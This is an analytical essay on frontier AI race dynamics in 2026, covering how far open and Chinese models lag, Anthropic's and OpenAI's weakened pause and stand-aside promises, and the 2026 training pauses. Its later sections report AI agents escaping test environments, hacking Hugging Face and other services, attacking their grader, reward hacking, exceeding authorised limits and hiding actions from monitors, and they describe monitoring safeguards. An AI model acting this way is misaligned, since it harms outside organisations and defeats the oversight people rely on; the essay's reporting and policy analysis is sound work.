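The four-month figure is based on a lenient test of whether open models have caught up. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of its test results, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must also score higher in Epoch's main estimate, the lag is six months. That is consistent with the average gap in scores of 8 points, which the leading developers take a little over six months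 to gain at their recent pace of about 15 points a year.

Estimates for hacking skill are similar. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking in October 2026, and open models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

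Other general comparisons fall in roughly the same range. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a lag of four to eight months, based on outside data. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis to calculate that GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking, because it has narrowed on AISI's hacking tests but widened slightly on Epoch's general index.

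A careful leader can't expect to keep a dangerous ability from others for long. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. In 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of the leading models within a year.

The leading open-weight models in these comparisons are Chinese, so the gap between the United States and China is similar. According to Epoch AI, every model to reach first place since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, averaging seven.

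Stanford University's 2026 AI Index instead considers the performance gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", Business Today (2026) reported, because the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025 and Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Part of the disagreement may come from measuring the gap in scores rather than months, since a small difference in scores can still take months to close. A 2.7% difference on Epoch's index would have been about 4 points at the time, or more than three months of progress, though this conversion is only an illustration because Epoch's scale has no natural zero. The two sources also differ on early 2025, when Stanford found that China's DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model, while Epoch places it 3 points below o1.

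Even on a single index, the measured length of a lead depends on the method. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models in jumps, so a follower's score rarely matches an earlier leader's exactly. An analyst can compare the follower with the leading model just above or just below it, or with a smooth line drawn through the leaders' scores.

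Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, falls between OpenAI's best models of early February and early March on Epoch AI's index. It was therefore either 5.3 or 4.4 months behind, depending on which model it is compared with, and the smooth line gives 5.1 months. The uncertainty in Kimi K3's score matters more than the choice among these methods, because its plausible scores correspond to lags from three to seven months. Five months is therefore a reasonable central estimate of China's lag in the summer of 2026, and Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months is well within the range.

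### Why public scores can mislead

These comparisons cover only models with enough public test results, and developers may privately have better models. Epoch's September data shows OpenAI in the lead throughout April and May 2026, but it has no score for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April. Someone relying on that data could have been wrong about which company was ahead.

Differences in release habits also distort the record. If two companies finish equally good models on the same day, but one releases its model immediately and the other spends three months on safety tests, the second will appear to be three months behind. A careful project may therefore have a longer lead than its public scores suggest. But its rivals may also be holding models back, perhaps for commercial reasons, so adding its own delay to its apparent lead could overstate the real one.

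A general score can also hide large differences in particular skills. When Kimi K3 came out, it was only about 5 points behind the best model on Epoch's index, but The Decoder reported that British and American government testers found it far behind the leading US models at offensive hacking. CAISI, the American agency involved, had also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. A careful project's lead matters most in the skills that could cause a catastrophe or speed up AI research, and a general index may measure that lead poorly.

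Developers can also tune a model to score highly on well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI thinks developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, because their models tend to do worse on private tests, which the developers could not have prepared for. If so, the true lag of open-weight models is longer than four months.

### How leads leak

A rival can catch up without repeating all of the leader's research. If it steals the weights of the leader's current model, the lead disappears until the leader builds something better. The rival still needs enough chips to run the model widely, and the weights don't include the code or expertise that produced them, so a single theft gives it a one-time gain. A spy who keeps passing on research methods could do more lasting damage, as Klaus Fuchs did when he helped the Soviet Union copy the plutonium bomb.

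A rival can distill a leading model by collecting its answers through ordinary customer accounts and training its own model on them. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 lagged so far behind at hacking. A model trained this way mostly learns what the answers demonstrate, and American companies try to stop their public models from helping with advanced attacks. Kimi K3 itself did not refuse to help the testers develop attacks.

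Researchers who change jobs take with them knowledge of which ideas worked and which wasted months of computing time. Published papers help everyone in the same way. Even a product launch helps competitors, because it shows that a method works and is worth the expense of copying.

Strong security can protect weights and code. A company can let fewer employees handle them, watch for large transfers of data and block customers who seem to be collecting answers to train another model (distillation). It may need far more than this to defend against a foreign government, as Karnofsky warned. But former employees will still remember what they learned, and a company that sells access to a model has to let customers see its answers. Keeping the model to itself would prevent distillation, but the company would lose the revenue from selling access.

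### When a small lead would grow

The length of a lead is the gap in capability divided by the follower's rate of progress. According to Epoch AI, the best scores have risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 before. At 15 points a year, a follower needs four months to close a 5-point gap. The table shows how this lead would change if AI research became three times faster.

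| Situation | Gap | Follower's speed | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 points | 15 a year | 4 months |
| Everyone speeds up at once | 5 points | 45 a year | about 40 days |
| Only the leader speeds up, for four months | 15 points | 15 a year | 12 months |
| The follower then speeds up too | 15 points | 45 a year | 4 months |

In the third row, the leader gains 15 points in four months while the follower gains 5, so the gap grows from 5 points to 15. By the rough conversion from the index's launch, the leader could then handle tasks eight times as long as the follower, up from twice as long at the start. If the leader stopped to work on safety, the follower would take a year to reach its level, compared with less than six weeks in the second row.

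In the last row, the follower discovers the faster way of working four months after the leader. The lead in time returns to four months, but the gap in capability remains three times as large. This happens if the follower retraces the leader's path at a constant delay. The larger gap gives the leader more power over its rival but no extra time for safety work.

How long a lead lasts depends mainly on whether the leader can keep the source of its extra speed to itself. If progress accelerates because of better chips or published methods, everyone can speed up at about the same time, and a small lead shrinks. The same happens if the leader sells rivals access to an AI system that is good at research. If the leader keeps the system private and uses it to build a better one, its lead can grow for as long as rivals have nothing similar.

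The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, suggests that a lead gained from a new method would not last long. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, and the pace of progress on Epoch AI's index has since risen from 6 points a year to 14. But DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had all released reasoning models by the end of February 2025, and DeepSeek's scored higher than o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first two. OpenAI had the method to itself for only a few months, at least in public.

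This is weaker evidence about a private system, because OpenAI showed everyone that its method worked when it began selling its reasoning models. AI companies already use their own systems in research, and one that found a much faster way to work could keep it secret. Withholding the system would also slow rivals that depended on distillation, since they would have no new answers to copy.

The lag of open-weight models has not grown this way so far. Epoch found only a small increase, from three months to four, and AISI found that the gap in hacking skill had narrowed. But these figures come from a period when the leading companies usually sold their best models within months of building them. A careful project that wanted a small lead to grow would probably have to stop selling its best models so soon and find another way to pay for its research.

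## Company promises to slow down or stand aside

A lead of three or four months improves safety only if the leading company uses it for safety work. Companies that are behind can also help by giving the leader more time. OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with a careful rival that was about to succeed, and Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safety measures. By mid-2026, both promises were much weaker.

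### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that the last stage of building AGI could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one came close to AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

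A promise like this could give a careful leader time it could not gain by itself. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of OpenAI and seven months ahead of the next company. If OpenAI stands aside, the lead grows from three months to seven, and OpenAI's researchers and chips become available to help.

OpenAI's promise is hard to apply because the company would judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough, and it has a financial reason to find fault. The promise also depends on a forecast of when the rival will build AGI, so if OpenAI's leaders doubted that AGI was near, they could keep competing until the rival had nearly finished. They could also believe that OpenAI would get there first, which is easy to believe when the leading company changes every few weeks. The charter doesn't specify whether "assisting" means lending staff, handing over chips or just ending OpenAI's own work.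 Any of these would be harder now that many more investors and customers depend on the company.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. But Altman's *Our principles* (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI without repeating the clause or mentioning the charter. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June, two months after the new principles appeared. OpenAI had neither clearly withdrawn the promise nor reaffirmed it, so a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

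Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That could include a joint pause, but he doesn't say what would trigger one or offer to let anyone else finish first. He has also given a reason to dislike the old clause, which would help one project finish first. According to Euronews, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" on his blog and argued that nobody should have the ring. The worry is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company that would otherwise have to stop.

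Critics have also pointed to OpenAI's mission statement. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that it no longer includes the word "safely". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, found that a 2024 revision cut the statement to one sentence about benefiting all of humanity. These changes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the 2018 charter describes the mission in almost the same words and discusses safety separately. The clause about standing aside matters more because it committed OpenAI to a specific sacrifice.

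### Anthropic's case for joining the race

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They argued that a company worried about AI should help build the most advanced systems, because some dangers appear only in the most capable models and researchers need access to those models to study them. As in Karnofsky's playbook, sales would also pay for the research, and other companies and governments could copy the safety practices. Anthropic published its policies partly because it wanted all leading developers to adopt similar ones, according to its *Responsible Capability Scaling*.

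OpenAI had argued similarly in its charter that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough and that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". The same reasoning has therefore helped justify two companies that now compete.

The main objection to careful companies is that starting one can speed up AI development. A new developer needs a lot of money for chips, and it attracts investors by promising better models soon. Its successes show competitors what works, and its existence gives them a reason to hurry. In Gan's model, adding a third company makes catastrophe much more likely. However, the companies in the model are identical, and a careful newcomer might behave differently from the other two.

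Yudkowsky doubted that good intentions would be enough. In a post written on his behalf, his MIRI colleague Rob challenged Anthropic and Google's DeepMind to publish their plans for alignment, as OpenAI had. Yudkowsky disagreed with OpenAI's plan but thought a written plan would at least expose a company's assumptions to criticism. He had the impression that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan, even a secret one. One commenter said that people probably shouldn't create for-profit AGI companies unilaterally. Another thought founding DeepMind and OpenAI had been a mistake, but rejected a rule against all such companies because humanity could then never build AGI.

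Karnofsky replied that a careful company need not release anything more advanced than its competitors had. Anthropic has not followed this rule, since both Claude 3 Opus and Fable 5 took first place on Epoch AI's index. Karnofsky also expected the race to continue without careful people. He conceded that a world where many people join AI companies seems worse than one where few do, but thought the second was no longer possible.

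His argument also depends on trusting a company's leaders. He admitted that their intentions were hard to check, but he gave some weight to common opinion about which companies were better. He disclosed that his wife owned shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave him a financial interest in the question.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on this trust. Suppose a careful company's entry brings dangerous systems three months closer for everyone. The company has a 30% chance of ending up six months ahead, and would spend that whole lead on safety. The world loses three months of preparation and gains an average of 1.8 months of safety work near the end. Entering the race is then worthwhile only if a month near the end is worth at least 1.7 times as much as an earlier month. If the company has only a 50% chance of keeping its promise to spend the lead on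 safety, the ratio must be at least 3.3.

### How others respond to safety work

The benefits of a careful company's safety work may also be smaller than they look, because other companies can respond by doing less of their own. AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products safe, since harmful products lead to lawsuits and regulation. They will tend to spend money on safety until another dollar would earn more spent on capability. Suppose a company would have spent $100 million on safety, but another organisation does $20 million of this work and publishes it. The company can cut its safety budget to $80 million and spend the other $20 million on building better models. The total amount of safety work is then unchanged, and the race is slightly faster.

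Governments and the public may adjust in a similar way. Alarming incidents make people demand more safety, which leads to fewer incidents, and people then lose interest. For example, companies had stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in July 2026. A careful developer that prevents small incidents may also prevent the alarm that would have produced stricter laws.

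Visible safety failures are most useful while AI systems are too weak to take over, because people can survive and learn from them. Once systems are strong enough to take over, the first clear sign of inadequate safety might be the takeover itself. Preventing visible failures too early could therefore be slightly harmful overall.

This equilibrium argument assumes that companies and governments adjust almost completely, but nobody has measured how much they adjust. Governments often react late or too weakly, and the incidents can hurt people. A careful company can also raise the alarm by publishing its own failures. The argument applies least to work that companies would not otherwise pay for, such as alignment methods for much more capable systems or ways to check that countries obey a treaty. A project that used its lead for such work would probably achieve more than one that used it to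 make its current products behave better.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) copied the idea of biosafety levels, which set stricter rules for laboratories that handle more dangerous organisms. Each of its AI Safety Levels paired a degree of danger with required precautions. Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the next level's requirements.

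Anthropic promised to test for danger every time its effective computing power grew fourfold. It aimed for the tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level, so a model should not have been able to become dangerous between tests. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

A footnote in Anthropic's policy said that dangerous models at other companies would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. But the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. Anthropic would then consult governments and explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

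Anthropic originally promised to define each safety level before it reached the one below, but dropped that promise in March 2025. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed it not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy. The old rules may therefore have been close to restricting the company, though this doesn't prove that it changed them for that reason.

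Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It still promised to maintain its existing protections against misuse, but moved its more ambitious standards into a list of industry-wide recommendations that it would not commit to following alone.

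| | 2023 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must delay | It cannot meet the safety requirements for the next level | It has a significant lead but no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or all its competitors have strong safety measures and it has not matched them |
| If rivals' models are dangerous | This is no excuse | This can help to justify going ahead, if the board and an outside trust approve |
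| Money for a pause | Anthropic plans its finances to allow one | No such promise |

The conditions for delay in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* apply only to a "highly capable" model, defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Version 3.4, from July 2026, clarified that faster research would not count if it only kept overall progress steady. For example, if the pace of progress would have halved without AI's help, and AI doubled it back to the old pace, the model would not cross the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might continue as before, whereas Anthropic wants to detect the start of rapid self-improvement.

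Anthropic must also have "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model. Public test scores are a poor guide to this because companies keep some of their best models private. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information it needs. This part of the policy doesn't require Anthropic to slow down if it is unsure whether it has a lead.

Even with a clear lead, Anthropic would have to delay only for a limited time, because the obligation ends once it no longer believes its lead is significant. The policy doesn't say how long a significant lead is. If Anthropic were five months ahead and considered anything under three months insignificant, it would have to spend only two months on safety. The leader in the 2013 model similarly takes precautions only up to the point where more caution would let its rival win.

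Neither condition requires a delay if a careless competitor is close behind, which may be the most dangerous case. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and version 3.4 adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the conditions don't cover. Both statements leave the company to decide at the time.

Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, took significant responsibility for the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He said the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he accepted that Anthropic had given people the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to resist the sirens. The 2023 text supports him only partly, because it allowed revisions but described an emergency much more extreme than ordinary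 competition from less careful companies.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic argued that the old policy had clearly presented its promise as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have said so if it had meant to pause only when others did. The critic called the change to a conditional policy "massive", and it is certainly large for anyone who supported or joined the company because of the pledge.

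A conditional promise has an advantage in Carlsmith's stag hunt, where each player wants to hold back only if the others do. By promising to match careful competitors, Anthropic assures them that it will not exploit their restraint. But the promise applies only if every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model is careful. If there were five such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of being careful, there would be only a 33% chance that all five were careful.

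### What makes a promise credible

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them. The board must first consult, but doesn't need the agreement of, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that chooses some directors. Similar rules existed in 2023 and did not preserve the pause pledge. By July 2026, Anthropic had published nine versions of the policy in less than three years.

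The Trust has gained some power since then. Version 3.0 requires the Trust and the board to both approve any risk report that relies heavily on the danger from rivals to justify going ahead. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval to choose the reviewers. These powers could make it harder for Anthropic to make a bad decision, but the company still writes the rules.

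Outside auditors have less reason to protect the company's business. Anthropic bars people with a financial interest in the company from serving as reviewers, and it lets reviewers publish their criticisms. But it has to hold a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report on a highly capable model withholds important information from the public. Reviewers have about 30 days to comment, which may be after the company has made its decision, and they cannot block that decision. A separate yearly audit checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, which is easier to establish than whether its models are safe.

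Without an outside auditor, a company judges for itself whether it has kept its promises. In 2024, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed several small lapses, including a set of tests finished three days late. It then extended the time allowed between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter interval led to rushed work. An independent auditor would be more useful in a serious case, particularly if it could confirm to rivals that the company was holding back, without revealing its technical secrets.

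Employees may notice a broken promise before any auditor does. Anthropic lets its employees report violations anonymously and says it will not use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Karnofsky argued in 2023 that even a vague voluntary standard could influence a company, because breaking it would bring bad publicity and upset the staff. But employees who own shares gain from the company's success, which may make them less willing to object.

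The secrecy that protects a lead can weaken this kind of pressure. Version 3.0 promised to share complete risk reports with all staff who had ordinary security clearance. Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to share them with at least 200 employees, while the others see a version with a few parts removed. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share more widely as the company grows. The change should make leaks less likely, but fewer people can now check the company's reasoning.

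A law can bind a company that has changed its mind, as well as the company's rivals. If every serious competitor had to meet the same standard, Anthropic would lose its main reason for refusing to commit alone. Anthropic says the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers. Karnofsky hoped that voluntary standards would help governments write such rules, because governments often copy methods that already work and hire the people who developed them. But an American law would not necessarily bind Chinese developers, which were about five months behind in the summer of 2026. Without an agreement with China, a pause of about that length could use up the American companies' lead.

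## The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke out of their test environment and attacked the model host Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal, but OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work after this and similar incidents.

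Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. RL comes after pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text.

| Company | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, after the July break-in | Some other research |
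| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its most advanced models | 20 September to 1 October | Product launches |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Over by 31 August | Most training |
| Anthropic | Riskier RL tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | Other RL training |
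| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Work on existing models |

### OpenAI

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research systems, and it shut down a service its training relied on, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI then checked each kind of work separately before resuming it. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in RL training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

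The break-in was only one of the reasons. On 7 August OpenAI had said that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking skill in its safety policy. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The policy required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing a model's development because of hacking risk. So a written company policy did affect development, although OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough.

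OpenAI used the time to isolate untrusted code from the internet and from its other systems, and to monitor its models more closely. Small detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators. If the investigators report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and this overhead continues after the pause.

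OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports encouraging results. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the break-in and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after those targets in 56% of trials when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. But OpenAI attributes this improvement to several long-running alignment projects, so a two-week pause can explain little of it. OpenAI also designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so the results are weaker evidence about new ones.

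OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and declared Astra safe enough to release on 1 September. Less than three weeks later, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days.

This time OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and barred internet access before resuming training on 1 October. The summer's work had therefore left serious gaps, some of which OpenAI found with a few more days of searching.

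Two outside AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found other flaws in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

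Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI continued developing the series, and by early December it had rated GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to improve AI as high, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

### Anthropic

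Anthropic slowed some of its work before the summer. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic threw away three days of RL training on Mythos Preview in February, after the model began reward hacking (finding ways to earn rewards without doing the task). By spring Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

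That month it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old work, and most had returned by early summer.

To learn how much faulty tasks matter, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 real sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment, attack other organisations' systems and tamper with its own rewards. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic sells, misbehaved less. The result suggests the April freeze was worthwhile. But the experiment used only faulty tasks, while ordinary training mixes a few of them with many sound ones.

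The spring work missed the systems that failed next. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' computers during hacking tests. An outside partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe.

Anthropic then paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests too. It also paused the riskier RL tasks for several weeks, during which it built a detector that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment was sealed.

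On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic disclosed its own pause 12 days later. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, judges that Anthropic's pause was smaller than OpenAI's, but Anthropic gave too little detail for a firm comparison.

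On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. This was the company's longest delay, and he said it did not follow an incident. Diario TI reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and had fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

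Anthropic also paused new frontier releases until it could better detect misuse. It had released two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, three weeks earlier, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site.

### Whether anyone spent a lead

OpenAI had no clear public lead to give up in August, since it was practically level with Anthropic on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic, its nearest rival, was also pausing some training around the same time, so it had little chance to pull ahead. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after what Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) described as the company's largest training run ever. OpenAI still launched a product during the September pause. According to Freedom Bunker, it unveiled GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus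 5.5.

OpenAI's two general pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if every rival had continued at full speed, pauses of that length would have shortened a typical lead of three or four months by about a quarter. OpenAI says that stricter security brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but did not say how long the delays were. Both pauses were mainly for repairs after a failure. They show that a company will stop for days or weeks when its own systems have just escaped, which is much easier to justify to staff and investors than stopping for a danger that has not yet appeared.

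Anthropic came closer to giving up some of its lead in April, when it withheld Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of the trend in hacking skill, and moved engineers to security. Freedom Bunker, citing Reuters, quotes Amodei as saying that holding back the Mythos models "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". His claim is plausible, but he has more reason than anyone to make it. A model of the same class went on general sale in June, so Anthropic held back for about two months.

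The six-week delay in pretraining is larger than any of the summer pauses and equals a third to a half of a typical lead over the nearest rival. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial", but Diario TI reports that he conceded it was small.

Anthropic's rivals did not wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The delay affects the next Claude model, not the ones already finished, so these releases do not show that Anthropic lost ground by waiting. Any loss would appear in 2027 and could be less than six weeks, since Anthropic's researchers can keep improving the design while they wait. Some of the time also goes into protecting the model's weights from theft, which helps Anthropic keep its lead.

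One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and calling this restraint. The company had already disclosed in late October, in its share sale prospectus, that it would delay the model by more than a month to protect it against theft. It therefore did not invent the explanation for Amodei's essay. But outsiders cannot tell whether the model would have been ready in November.

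A delay also gives up more progress when progress is faster. Freedom Bunker reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that perhaps 80% of the increase came from AI doing AI research. At that pace, Anthropic makes as much progress in six weeks as it previously made in 12. It therefore gave up more progress than the length of its delay suggests, though it is still moving much faster than it was two years ago. The estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

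A company can hold back a release without slowing its research. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In November, people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic said both companies had unreleased models far more capable than their products. A company that uses such a model to build the next one could extend its lead while appearing cautious.

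Anthropic has adopted a waiting period to limit this. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company may use that model for safety research but not for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days grossly inadequate. He supposes that rapid self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add up to 12 weeks, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add up to about 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because the previous model can continue the research during each wait.

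### Attempts to slow down together

Both companies had said before the summer that one developer should not have to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-funded developers in several countries stopped on the same terms. OpenAI wanted democratic governments to set the rules, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted its view that no single company should decide the pace.

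In July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that the letter asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. That made the letter easier to sign but also meant no company had to change its plans.

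Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so he thinks researchers could now use the extra time. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would use it for more careful operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model.

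His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

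Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, and Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither had endorsed the whole plan. They had accepted the part that demands least of a company, since evaluators can monitor its work without slowing it down. But the evaluators could matter a great deal if they let rivals confirm that a leader is holding back.

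Six METR researchers have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

Governments also took steps, though none of these obliges any developer to slow down. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on superintelligence. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped system for a deliberate attack.

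### Opposition, and proposals for a law

In September, Trump dismissed the idea of pacing, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". His adviser David Sacks argued that Amodei should not be running Anthropic if he really thinks AI could end humanity. Amodei answers that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, told the companies to police themselves without needing anyone's permission or a cartel. ETV Bharat reported that he cited Meta's delay of a model over safety and security concerns. The 2026 pauses partly support him, since OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work though no law required it. But they chose when to stop and when to resume, and OpenAI had another escape within weeks of resuming. Amodei replies that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public.

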